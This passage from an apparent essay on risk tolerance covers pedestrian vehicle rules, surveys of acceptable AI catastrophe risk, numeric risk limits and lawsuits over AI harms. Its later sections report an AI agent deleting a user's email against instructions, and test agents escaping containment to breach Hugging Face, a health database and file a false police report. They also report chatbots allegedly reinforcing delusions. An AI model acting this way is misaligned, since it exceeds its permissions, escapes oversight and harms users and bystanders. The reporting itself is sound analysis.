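One federal safety rule probably increased the danger to pedestrians. In 2009 NHTSA required roofs to withstand three times the vehicle's weight, to protect occupants in rollovers. Many manufacturers complied by thickening the pillars beside the windscreen, which blocked more of the driver's view. Over two decades the area hidden from the driver nearly doubled in the Chevrolet Silverado, though it grew by only about 25 percent in the Ford F-150. The pillars can't account for all of this growth, because taller hoods also hide people. But a rule meant to protect people inside a vehicle can endanger people outside it when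 the regulator doesn't measure its effect on them.

### Rules to protect pedestrians in 2026

Governments agreed on an international standard for pedestrian protection in 2008, and many countries have adopted it. The United States helped write it but has never made it compulsory. NHTSA proposed doing so in *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Pedestrian Head Protection* (2024). Testers would strike the hood with dummy heads representing a six-year-old child and an average man. The force on the head would have to stay below a set limit in impacts at up to 25 miles an hour. Insurance Journal (2024) reported that pickups and large SUVs did not then meet the international standard.

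The proposal is modest. NHTSA estimated that it would save 67 lives a year, less than 1 percent of the 7,522 pedestrians killed in 2022. Even at 25 miles an hour, only about 15 percent of pedestrian deaths involve a head hitting the top of the hood. A manufacturer could pass the test by making the hood softer without lowering it.

But the proposal has stalled. FR Tracker, a website that follows federal rules, still listed it as a proposal in February 2026. An executive order of January 2025 also requires agencies to take ten deregulatory actions for every new regulation, according to Covington's *Federal Vehicle Safety at Midyear* (2026). According to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation’s 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026), the law firm's review of the government's plans in July, driverless cars are the priority and most other rules have to wait.

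Buyers now get some information about pedestrian safety. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program Final Decision Notice* (2024) added pedestrian protection to the agency's safety ratings from the 2026 model year. The agency then postponed the tests after carmakers asked for more time, according to Kelley Blue Book's *Government Will Delay New Car Safety Rules*. NHTSA published the first results in September 2026 in *Trump’s Transportation Department Releases First-Ever Pedestrian Safety Test Results*, and 102 models from 10 manufacturers passed.

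A model that fails can still go on sale. Schmitt (2026), in *We Don't Need to Ban Pick Up Trucks to Take Action*, calls the rating "a half measure at best" because it is separate from the familiar five stars and appears only on NHTSA's website. A more basic weakness is that buyers who read crash ratings to protect their own children gain nothing from a softer hood. Even when ratings covered features that benefit the buyer, such as rear cameras and stability control, NHTSA found that only about 70 percent of vehicles had them until they became compulsory.

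Braking technology may help more. A 2024 NHTSA rule requires new vehicles to brake automatically for pedestrians, including in the dark. In November 2026 the agency proposed moving the deadline for major manufacturers from 2029 to 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Nearly all new vehicles already have some form of automatic braking, but tests showed that current systems often fail at high speed or in low light. NHTSA treats those failures as a reason to give manufacturers more time, but they are also a reason for urgency, since most pedestrian deaths happen after dark.

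*Pedestrian and Cyclist Safety* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined how well drivers can see. GAO recommended that the Department of Transportation choose a way to measure what drivers can't see, then fully analyse the risk to pedestrians and cyclists and respond to it. The department agreed to the measurement but, GAO reports, rejected the rest.

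### Why so clear a harm has brought so little restriction

As with the factory's fumes, nobody can identify the people whom extra weight kills. If an extra 1,000 pounds per vehicle raises deaths in collisions from 100 to 145, no investigator can tell which 45 people died because of the weight. Each death looks like an ordinary crash, with a driver to blame. AI may create the same difficulty. If a medical chatbot makes patients slightly more likely to ignore a serious symptom, some of them will die because of it, but their families will see only a late diagnosis. The victims of second-hand smoke are also hard to identify, yet it was regulated, so a lack of identifiable victims can delay regulation but doesn't always prevent it.

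The authorities also collected little information about the danger. Schmitt says that nobody had compiled the heights of vehicles' hoods until the magazine Consumer Reports did so a few years ago, and that she had measured hoods herself with a tape measure when she wrote her book on pedestrian deaths. For years, people who worried about tall hoods had no measurements comparable to the figure that Hirayama's study gave opponents of smoking.

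Another reason is that large vehicles protect the people who buy them. A parent who sees more pickups on the road has a good reason to buy one, which gives the next parent a stronger reason to do the same. Bonnefon and colleagues found the same social dilemma with driverless cars. Smokers couldn't use this defence, because lighting a cigarette doesn't protect anyone from other people's smoke.

The number of people affected also matters, but it can't be the whole explanation. Light trucks now make up most new vehicles sold in the United States, while smokers were a shrinking minority when the strictest bans arrived. Motorcyclists are a much smaller minority than smokers, yet they persuaded most states to repeal helmet laws. They were well organised and cared a great deal, and the laws mainly protected the same riders who wanted them repealed. Almost everyone is sometimes a pedestrian, but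 few people think of themselves mainly as pedestrians or vote accordingly.

Restrictions also burden some users more than others. A smoker can step outside for five minutes, but a plumber may need a pickup. Schmitt considers a ban on pickups politically impossible and too extreme, and would rather start with the kits that owners buy to raise their trucks further. *The Growing Vehicle Problem That California Needs to Address* (Steve Price, 2026) proposes a tax on oversized vehicles. This would let the plumber keep his truck while discouraging people who don't need one, much as charging motorcyclists to ride without a helmet would still let those who most want to do it. States and cities can also act, though *A Missing Piece in Your Vision Zero Plan* (Pethani, 2026) describes their influence over vehicle design as limited.

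Governments elsewhere have gone further. France taxes the heaviest new cars by weight. In February 2024 Paris held a referendum on tripling parking charges for visitors' heavy cars, and about 55 percent voted in favour, on a turnout of only about 6 percent.

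## What surveys show about the AI risk people will tolerate

Parisians voted on heavy cars, but no country has held a referendum on how much danger from AI to allow, so surveys are the nearest substitute. Most respondents want AI to be very safe, but it is hard to work out how safe, because many questions let them ask for more safety without giving anything up.

### Australians and a 1 percent chance of catastrophe

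Some unusually specific questions come from the 2025 Survey Assessing Risks from Artificial Intelligence, or SARA, which had 933 Australian respondents. Noetel (2026), in *Australia's AI safety gap is 4,000 times bigger than you think*, gives these results:

- 94 percent expected AI systems to be at least as safe as commercial aviation.
- 80 percent would support delaying advanced AI by ten years to cut the risk of catastrophe from 5 percent to 0.5 percent, and a majority would support even a fifty-year delay.
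- Half would refuse a 1 percent risk of catastrophe even if AI solved climate change and lengthened lives by 20 years.

The 94 percent figure is the least informative, because respondents can say they want AI to be as safe as flying without giving anything up. Most people would presumably like cars to be that safe too, but they still drive. It is also unclear how the standard applies to a chatbot that invents a reference in a student's essay, since that error has no obvious equivalent in flying.

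The question about delay is better because it makes people weigh safety against delay. Its 5 percent figure is also realistic. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, quoted in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 5 percent was the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power. The mean was 16.2 percent, because a minority gave much higher numbers.

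Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what AI would do in the meantime. Noetel's article doesn't define a catastrophe, but if it means the death of a tenth of humanity, or 800 million people, cutting its probability by 4.5 percentage points would save 36 million lives in expectation. A ten-year delay would lead to more deaths than that only if AI would otherwise have saved more than 3.6 million lives a year. For a fifty-year delay, the threshold is 720,000 a year, which AI might plausibly exceed if it sped up medical research. Few respondents probably did this calculation, and people may find it easy to postpone benefits they have never had.

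More surprisingly, half of the Australians would refuse a 1 percent risk. A 1 percent chance of death is 10,000 micromorts, about the risk a motorcyclist who rides 3,000 miles a year faces over twelve years. Even if the catastrophe would kill everyone, a person with 40 years left to live would give up about five months of life on average in return for 20 extra years. Someone who thought only of herself and believed the offer should accept it.

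The people who refused may have doubted that AI would deliver the benefits. They may have been thinking of later generations, who would lose everything if humanity died out. Or they may have felt that nobody is entitled to take such a gamble with other people's lives, as Calabresi's students apparently did when they refused the god's gift. People may also object to any stated chance of catastrophe and pay little attention to its size. Asking a separate group about a 0.1 percent risk would test this. If just as many refused, the 1 percent figure would be of little use to a regulator.

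SARA's results could also reflect who asks the questions. The Effective Altruism Infrastructure Fund, which supports a movement that is very worried about catastrophic risks, paid for the 2024 edition. But a commercial pollster found similar unease. In Roy Morgan's *Growing majority of Australians believe AI creates more problems than it solves* (2025), 65 percent of 3,543 Australians agreed with the statement in the title, and 25 percent thought AI posed a risk of human extinction within twenty years. Campaigners' summaries need more careful reading. Safe AI Campaign's *Australian attitudes towards AI regulation* (2026) says that "most" Australians think the risks of AI outweigh the benefits, but gives a figure of 46 percent.

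### Where "4,000 times riskier than flying" comes from

Noetel also writes that AI is at least 4,000 times as risky as commercial aviation according to expert forecasters, and 30,000 times according to AI experts. He gives the risk of flying as 1 in 30 million per flight and the risk of an AI catastrophe as 2 to 12 percent by 2100. Those figures can't be compared directly, because a flight lasts a few hours and the forecasts cover about 75 years. Dividing 2 percent by 1 in 30 million gives 600,000, not 4,000, so Noetel must have calculated the ratio differently.

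His article doesn't show the calculation, but this one reproduces both of his numbers:

1. Commercial flights kill about 150 people a year.
2. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament on threats to humanity. Its superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, put the chance that AI would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 at 2.13 percent. That included a 0.38 percent chance of extinction.
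3. Count 8 billion deaths for extinction and 800 million for a lesser catastrophe. The expected number of deaths is 0.0038 × 8 billion + 0.0175 × 800 million, or about 44 million.
4. Over 75 years, that is about 590,000 deaths a year, or roughly 4,000 times 150.

The AI specialists in the same tournament put the chance of catastrophe at 12 percent and the chance of extinction at 3 percent. Their figures imply about 4.2 million deaths a year, 28,000 times as many as flying causes.

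If this is how Noetel did it, he compared deaths per year in both cases, which is reasonable. But the result depends heavily on the forecasts, which are informed guesses. The two groups' estimates of catastrophe differ by a factor of almost six, and the tournament took place before the release of ChatGPT. More than two-thirds of the superforecasters' expected deaths come from the 0.38 percent chance of extinction. Someone who thinks AI could kill a tenth of humanity but not all of it would get a factor of about 1,500. The calculation spreads the deaths evenly over 75 years, although the risk may be much higher in some years than in others.

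The factor changes again when we compare the risks to one person. Dividing 590,000 deaths among 8 billion people gives each person a risk of 74 micromorts a year, whereas a single flight carries about a thirtieth of a micromort. Someone who takes ten flights a year would therefore face about 220 times as much risk from AI as from flying, and would have to take about six flights a day for the two risks to be equal.

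The word "catastrophe" can also cover events that kill nobody. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that experts gave 18 of 24 AI risks more than a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if companies and governments carry on as they are. But the experts could count $100 billion of damage, or the collapse of privacy, as catastrophic. Using those percentages in the calculation above would treat such events as though they killed 800 million people.

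The superforecasters' figure is not especially high by the standards that regulators apply to individual risk. It is less than a tenth of a motorcyclist's risk and just inside the British HSE's limit for the public of 100 micromorts a year, though the AI specialists' figure, about 520, is far above that limit. The risk is so hard to tolerate mostly because so many people would die together. HSE has a separate limit of once in 5,000 years for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The superforecasters' estimate exceeds it, at one AI catastrophe in about 3,500 years, with at least 800 million deaths.

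### How people combine risk and benefit

Philipp Brauner and colleagues at RWTH Aachen University applied the methods of the psychometric studies to AI. They gave 1,100 Germans 71 statements about what AI might do in areas such as driving, medicine, art and war. Participants rated how likely, risky and beneficial each development was, and how good or bad it was overall. They thought many of the developments were likely, but often considered them risky and of little value.

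Brauner and colleagues then used regression to predict the overall value people gave each statement. The coefficient was 0.71 for benefit and −0.50 for risk. If an application of AI is one standard deviation more beneficial and one standard deviation riskier than average, people should value it 0.21 standard deviations more than average. Perceived likelihood made no significant difference. Benefit and risk together explained about 96 percent of the variance between statements, but each statement's value was averaged across more than a thousand people. Sjöberg's warning about averages therefore applies here too, and the result explains much less about why one person welcomes a medical chatbot and another doesn't.

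Two related studies suggest that the weights people give risk and benefit vary between groups. When Brauner and colleagues compared the public with 119 academic AI experts, the experts saw less risk and more benefit. They gave risk only about a third as much weight as benefit, while the public gave it about half. In a small study of 52 Germans and 60 Chinese people, the Chinese participants were more optimistic about AI but gave risk and benefit almost equal weight. The Germans gave risk about 47 percent as much weight as benefit, compared with 71 percent in the large survey, so the exact weights aren't very reliable. But people in all these groups would tolerate more risk from a more useful system, as Starr assumed, so they probably don't have one limit for everything called AI.

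Experts and the public may agree more about the dangers than these differences suggest. In another survey, AI researchers and the public ranked the risks similarly and differed more over the benefits. Only 3 percent of the researchers mentioned existential risks when asked in an open question what one thing about AI worried them most. That is compatible with a median estimate of 5 percent for extinction or something nearly as bad, because a researcher can take a 5 percent chance seriously and still worry more about a harm she thinks is almost certain. But it is a reason to be cautious about surveys that mention catastrophe before asking how people feel about it.

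The choice of respondents can affect the results even more than the question does. Before anyone had spoken at a public event at Harvard, the audience's median estimate of the same risk was in the 40 to 60 percent range. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes much of the gap between that estimate and the researchers' 5 percent to the kind of people who chose to attend.

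### The rules people prefer

In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) asked 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States to choose between pairs of imaginary regulations. Each regulation aimed either to make people safer or to promote innovation. Either governments or technology firms would write it, and it would apply either nationally or internationally. Because the researchers combined these features at random, they could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

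People chose regulations aimed at safety about 56 percent of the time and those aimed at innovation about 44 percent, a gap of 12 percentage points. This understates the preference for safety, because in about 43 percent of the pairs both regulations had the same aim. Where the aims differed, people must have chosen safety about 60 percent of the time. In SARA, 72 percent of Australians put managing risks ahead of driving innovation when asked directly. The 60 percent figure may be more realistic, since people had other features to consider, but it also includes careless respondents, whose random answers pull it towards 50 percent.

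The preference was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States. It was modest in India, and in China it was so weak that it could have been due to chance. People who considered AI risky, unpredictable and likely to affect them personally cared more about safety. Left-wing and right-wing respondents wanted much the same rules.

The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports larger majorities among 1,007 likely US voters. The institute, which favours stronger oversight of AI, designed and ran the poll itself. Voters preferred mandatory safety standards to no regulation by 78 percent to 8, and preferred them to a ban on more powerful AI by 66 percent to 21. When the only choices were a ban and no regulation, 63 percent chose the ban.

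In the first of those questions, only 8 percent chose the option that left AI unregulated and made users responsible for any illegal activity, a position close to the argument that a dangerous tool needs only a responsible operator. However, the winning option mentioned preventing bioweapons and keeping AI under human control, which few people would oppose. The 86 percent who agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed off switch did not have to consider what it would cost or whether anyone knows how to build one. Support for federal oversight ranged from 59 to 78 percent depending on the question, so it is much clearer that a majority supports it than how large that majority is.

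Neither poll shows whether people object to AI risks because someone else imposes them. Lundgren and Tallberg and the AI Policy Institute varied the rules and the wording, but not whether the people in danger had agreed to the risk. Brauner and colleagues' statements didn't isolate this either. An experiment could test it by describing an AI system with a fixed chance of killing a fixed number of people, then telling half the respondents that only people who sign up are in danger and the other half that the same number are in danger without having been asked. The driverless-car surveys by Bonnefon and colleagues came fairly close to this, but they varied whom the car would kill, not whether that person had consented.

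Lundgren and Tallberg asked separately about AI in the workplace, in policing and in war. People preferred that governments rather than technology firms set the rules for policing and war, but had no clear preference for the workplace. People may want more public control where they can't opt out, since an employee can sometimes find another job but a citizen can't choose another police force. But policing and war are traditional jobs of government, which could explain the result equally well.

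### Using AI is not agreeing to its risks

More than a billion people now use AI, but this does not necessarily mean that they accept its risks. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, found that half of Australians use AI regularly and 65 percent expect benefits from it, although trust and acceptance are low.

Inferring acceptance from use works fairly well for motorcycles. A rider who sells his motorcycle escapes nearly all of the 840 micromorts a year, so if he knows the danger and keeps riding, he probably thinks it is worth it. With AI, the inference depends on which danger a person could escape by giving it up:

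- If a chatbot might give her bad medical advice, she can avoid the danger by not asking it.
- A fraudster can use AI to imitate her bank whether or not she has ever used AI herself.
- Her employer can still replace her with AI, and if she refuses to learn how to use it, she may be more likely to lose her job.
- If AI causes a global catastrophe, people who never used it will die along with everyone else.

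Suppose a chatbot is worth $200 a year to a woman. If the superforecasters are right, AI also exposes her to 74 micromorts a year, a cost of $740 at $10 each. If she alone cancels her subscription, she loses the $200 and still faces almost all of the $740. But a law abolishing AI would leave her, and anyone else in her position, $540 better off. She can therefore consistently use the chatbot every day and vote for the law.

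A person's use of a chatbot shows that its value to her outweighs the extra risk her own use creates for her. It doesn't show whether she accepts the risk she would face even if she didn't use it. Lederberg complained about nuclear power that he didn't know where he could emigrate. His complaint applies even more strongly to AI, because someone who moved to another country would still face the same risk of global catastrophe.

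One limit of the argument is that users aren't just bystanders, because their money and attention help AI companies grow. If a billion users shared equal responsibility for 590,000 expected deaths a year, each would add about 590 micromorts a year to the risk borne by humanity as a whole, far more than the 37 or so that a motorcyclist imposes on other people. Each user's true share must be much smaller, though not zero, since investors also pay for AI research and companies would continue it without any one customer.

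Another limit is that some people give things up on principle. A vegetarian may know that one person's diet barely affects the meat industry and still refuse to eat meat. If most people were sure that AI was likely to kill their children, a large boycott would be more likely than a billion users. Widespread use is some evidence that most people don't hold this fear very strongly, but not that they have agreed to the risk. The number of users also overstates how many people chose to use AI, because employers install it on their staff's computers and search engines place AI-written answers above the results.

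People who like a product can also want strict rules for it. *Australians back AI rules as trust gap remains wide* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that 70 percent of Australians in a Tech Policy Design Institute survey said they would use AI more if strong rules were in place. People often predict their own behaviour badly, so use might rise far less than this suggests. But their answer makes sense for anyone who distrusts the companies more than the technology, and according to Noetel, only 23 percent of Australians trust technology companies to ensure that AI is safe.

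### Limits in numbers

In older industries, governments often state the risk they will tolerate as a number. Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, describe how nuclear regulators set limits and make operators prove they meet them. The Federal Aviation Administration requires that catastrophic failures occur less than once per billion flight hours, according to *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025).

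The table compares these limits with the forecasts and with the risk that half of Australians refused. It assumes that the 1 percent in the survey question covers the period to 2100. For aviation, it treats AI as a single aircraft that never lands, an image Russell has used.

| Forecast, survey answer or limit | Chance per year | Chance over 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe, according to AI specialists | 1 in 590 | 12% |
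| AI catastrophe, according to superforecasters | 1 in 3,500 | 2.1% |
| Catastrophic risk that half of Australians refuse | 1 in 7,500 | 1% |
| US limit for damage to a reactor's core | 1 in 10,000 | 0.75% |
| French limit for reactor failure | 1 in 100,000 | 0.075% |
| Aviation limit, for one aircraft flying without a break | 1 in 114,000 | 0.066% |
| US limit for a large release of radioactivity | 1 in 1 million | 0.0075% |
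| Russell's limit for extinction by AI | 1 in 100 million | 0.000075% |

Every limit in the table is stricter than the 1 percent risk that half of Australians refused. Their answer is therefore no evidence that any of these limits is too strict, but it doesn't help to choose between them, because a person who refuses 1 percent might accept 0.5 percent or refuse one in a million. The finding that 94 percent wanted AI to be as safe as aviation doesn't determine a limit either, because this could mean 1 in 30 million per use, or 1 in 114,000 per year for AI as a whole.

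The official limits also apply to one reactor or one aircraft at a time. The United States has about 94 reactors, so if each only just met the American limit, one of them would suffer core damage about once a century. Such an accident may kill nobody, as at Three Mile Island in 1979. A regulator who allowed each of twenty AI models a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of causing a global catastrophe would allow a combined yearly chance of about 1 in 500. A limit for AI therefore has to cover all the systems together.

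AI companies have not given their own figure for the risk they will tolerate. After a summit in Seoul in 2024, twelve of them published safety frameworks, documents that explain how they will manage catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored each framework on 65 criteria based on practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic. All twelve scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk the company will tolerate. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them.

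A framework can require safeguards without stating how much risk is tolerable. For example, a company might promise stronger security once a model can give real help to someone making a biological weapon. That is more useful than a vague promise to be careful, but it doesn't specify what chance of an attack is acceptable once the security is in place. As Stelling and colleagues point out, the company still decides how much risk is acceptable when it chooses its safeguards, and outsiders can't easily question a limit nobody has written down. The scores measure what companies put in writing, so a company could be more or less careful than its framework suggests.

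A good reason to leave out the number is that AI companies can't yet calculate their risks as nuclear operators do. A company that promised to stay below 1 in a million could not show that it had kept its promise, and it would be tempted to choose whichever method gave the lowest estimate. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), 166 experts agreed strongly that conflicts of interest can influence how limits are set. They were much less sure whether limits should take the form of numerical values or ranges, and 32 percent neither agreed nor disagreed.

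The experts surveyed by Schuett and colleagues opposed letting AI companies set limits alone, with an average score of −1.43 on a scale from −2 to 2. They also disagreed, less strongly, with leaving it to governments alone, and preferred panels that represent several groups. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) calls for public deliberation about acceptable failure rates for high-risk AI, which no major jurisdiction has yet set. It notes that some new uses, such as emergency response, have no accident record, so regulators can't infer an acceptable rate from past behaviour as Starr tried to do. They would have to ask people, but of nine ways to justify a limit, the surveyed experts gave the least support to basing it on people's preferences.

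## Who has been harmed by AI products, and who must pay

Few governments have set limits on the risk that AI companies may impose, so many people harmed by AI products have sued. Most of their lawsuits are unfinished, and the public knows about them largely from complaints, which set out what one side hopes to prove. An important difference among the cases is whether the people harmed had chosen to use the product or had no involvement with it.

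### People who used a chatbot

Sewell Setzer was 14 when he died by suicide in Florida in February 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI, an app whose chatbots play fictional characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the app's maker in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of her claims proceed. Conway declined at that stage to treat the chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. She also let Garcia claim that the app was a defective product because of its design, but not because of the ideas its characters expressed. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the app had caused Sewell's death.

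The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian who died by suicide in April 2025, sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, that August. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they claim wrongful death, strict product liability and negligence, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). OpenAI replied in November 2025 that Adam's misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death. It pointed out that its terms barred minors from using ChatGPT without a parent's consent and anyone from using it for self-harm.

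This defence comes close to arguing that Adam accepted the risk himself, but he was too young to meet Mill's conditions for choosing his own dangers. His parents allege that the conversations made his state of mind worse. If they are right, the product weakened the judgement he needed to stop using it, which a motorcycle doesn't do to its rider.

In January 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped 13 suits against OpenAI, including *Raine* (Daily Journal, *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides*, 2026), and put them on hold until a trial judge took over (MLex, *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court*, 2026). By 1 December the group had grown to 33 suits (The San Francisco Focal, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026), and there was still no verdict in *Raine*.

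State governments have also sued OpenAI on behalf of users, Florida in June 2026 and eight more states on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states' main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety, especially to parents. If the states can prove this, OpenAI will find it harder to argue that users accepted the danger, because people can't accept a risk that a company has hidden from them.

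### OpenClaw and its owners' contacts

OpenClaw is a free AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself. Since its release in November 2025, many people have let it read their messages, open their files and act through their accounts, because it can do little without that access. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, says in *OpenClaw is the bad boy of AI agents* (Goldman, 2026) that greater access makes such systems both more interesting and more dangerous.

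In February 2026, OpenClaw began deleting messages from the inbox of Summer Yue, a director of AI safety at Meta, although she had told it to confirm before acting. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to her computer, according to Krebs on Security (2026). Much like the motorcyclist, Yue chose to use the tool and knew more about its dangers than most people, and the email she lost was her own.

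Unlike a motorcyclist who rides without a helmet, other owners have endangered people besides themselves. The security tester Jamieson O'Reilly found hundreds of OpenClaw installations whose control pages were open to anyone on the internet. He warned that an intruder could read months of an owner's private conversations and write to the owner's contacts in the owner's name. Those contacts had not installed OpenClaw and probably didn't know that a friend had.

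An attack on the AI coding assistant Cline installed OpenClaw, another AI tool, on thousands of computers without their owners' consent, according to Krebs on Security.

Singapore's technology regulator, IMDA, accepts that people may choose to take these risks. Its *Case Study* (2026) counts more than 400 known security flaws related to the AI agent OpenClaw by late April, over ten of them critical, although its developers had since fixed many. By default, the agent can open any file its owner can. IMDA says that giving it broad powers should be "an intentional decision" rather than the result of settings the owner overlooked.

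This is good advice about the owner's risk, but an owner can't make an intentional decision for his friends. Ben Seri, a security executive, suggested to Goldman that ordinary users should experiment with OpenClaw as if they were handling a highly explosive material in a chemistry lab. That comparison fits OpenClaw better than the motorcycle does, because an explosion can injure everyone in the building.

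### The killing of Suzanne Adams

Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself in Greenwich, Connecticut, on 5 August 2025. He had spent hundreds of hours talking to ChatGPT. The bank that administers Adams's estate sued OpenAI that December, and Soelberg's estate sued separately later that month. Both allege that ChatGPT reinforced his delusions, including a belief that people close to him wanted to kill him. The bank alleges that ChatGPT "eagerly accepted every seed" of his delusional thinking, as quoted by Courthouse News.

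The two suits are unusually close to a controlled comparison because they involve the same product, conversations and day, but Soelberg used ChatGPT and Adams, according to the bank, never did. OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the Soelberg case because state courts were already dealing with the Adams case, but he refused in April 2026. According to Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026), he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and that OpenAI may have known different things about self-harm and harm to others. The two estates could therefore get different verdicts.

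Two other suits by third parties also centre on what the company knew. A woman has sued OpenAI over the mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, alleging that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman. OpenAI says it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). That defence looks harder to use in the second suit, brought by a woman who alleges that a ChatGPT user stalked her. She says OpenAI called her report about him "extremely serious and troubling" but did not restrict his account (Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*).

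In all three cases a person committed the violence, so OpenAI can argue that the user is to blame, as people who compare AI with tools do. But a court can hold two parties responsible for one injury, so the company could still have to pay even if the user is to blame.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left the environment meant to contain them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. No user was involved. Hundreds of agents took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. OpenAI has said it learned what had happened only when Hugging Face told it, days later.

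In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let’s Treat It That Way* (2026), Keith Porcaro, who teaches law at Duke University, calls the reported loss of data "fairly benign", since the agents had taken answers to a test. But OpenAI later disclosed that its agents had also breached several other services. A November complaint by advocacy groups against five AI companies lists more incidents, including unauthorised access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law*, 2026).

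California sued OpenAI on 16 November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleges that the company misled the public about its safeguards and that its testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that unreasonably interferes with the rights of the whole community. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. An OpenAI spokesman replied that the suit seems to single the company out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that OpenAI had strengthened its safeguards and published detailed reports since the hack.

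California's suit makes a nuisance claim, which lets a court act against a danger before it hurts more people. This is closer to Nozick's policy of forbidding a risk than to his policies of paying for it, and compensating Hugging Face is not the suit's main aim. Courts disagree about how broadly nuisance law applies. A California appeal court used it in 2017 to make former producers of lead paint pay to remove the paint from old houses, but Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to a maker of opioid painkillers.

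The state also argues that people who use internet-connected computers should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' experiments. If ten million organisations each spent $200 on extra protection, the total would be $2 billion, and one company could probably contain its tests for much less. But those organisations need some protection from human criminals anyway, so AI companies are responsible for only part of the cost.

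### What a user accepts and a bystander does not

American courts have long held that people who knowingly take a risk may lose the right to damages if they are hurt. In the classic example, *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement* (1929), James Murphy broke his kneecap on the Flopper, a moving belt at Coney Island that threw people off their feet. He had watched others fall before he stepped on. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that "the timorous may stay at home" and ruled against him.

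The doctrine of *assumption of risk* generally requires that the injured person knew of the particular danger, understood it and faced it voluntarily. Most states no longer treat every such choice as a complete bar to compensation. A jury often reduces the award in proportion to the person's share of the responsibility, so if the injury is worth $1 million and the jury finds the user 30 percent responsible, he gets $700,000. Courts still commonly deny compensation for injuries caused by dangers inherent in a sport.

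The doctrine covers only dangers the person knew about. A motorcyclist accepts that he has no steel shell to protect him, but he doesn't accept brakes that fail because the factory left out a part. Similarly, an adult who relies on a chatbot's tax advice probably knows that chatbots make mistakes. It is much less obvious that someone who starts using a chatbot for company has accepted that it may reinforce a delusion.

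The case that established modern strict liability for products, *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products* (1963), concerned a power tool, an example often cited by people who say that users should answer for what they do with AI. A piece of wood flew out of a combination saw, drill and lathe and hit the man using it on the forehead. The California Supreme Court held that a manufacturer must pay when a defect in something it sells injures a person, even if the manufacturer was careful.

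Six years later the same court extended this protection to people who had not bought or used the product. In *Elmore v. American Motors* (1969), Sandra Elmore was driving a nearly new Rambler when it swerved across the road and hit an oncoming car. There was evidence that part of the Rambler's drive shaft had come loose. The crash led to claims on behalf of people in both cars, and the court overturned judgments in favour of the manufacturer and the dealer.

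The judges thought bystanders should, if anything, have "greater protection than the consumer or user" when the maker can reasonably foresee that a defect will injure them, because a buyer can inspect a car and choose a reputable manufacturer, while the people in the oncoming car could do neither. A bystander can still lose compensation for being careless, for example by running into the road without looking, but a manufacturer can't argue that he accepted the defect by buying the car.

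*Elmore* should help Adams's estate more than any argument about the risks her son accepted. The estate still has to persuade a court that ChatGPT is a product, that its design was defective, that the defect helped to cause the killing, and that OpenAI could have foreseen such a result. Cause will probably be harder to prove than in *Elmore*, because Soelberg decided to kill, whereas Elmore's car swerved because a part had failed.

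*Elmore* is less useful to Hugging Face because the rule applies to products that a company puts on the market, and the agents were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. Someone harmed by such a test would usually have to prove negligence, meaning a failure to take reasonable care, or rely on another legal theory.

### Errors that users could have checked

In June 2026 a German court held Google liable for the AI-written summaries that appear above its search results. Schneier (2026) reports in *AI and Liability* that the court treated the summaries as Google's own statements and rejected the defence that "users can check for themselves". A company may similarly argue that everyone knows AI makes mistakes, so people who believe it have only themselves to blame.

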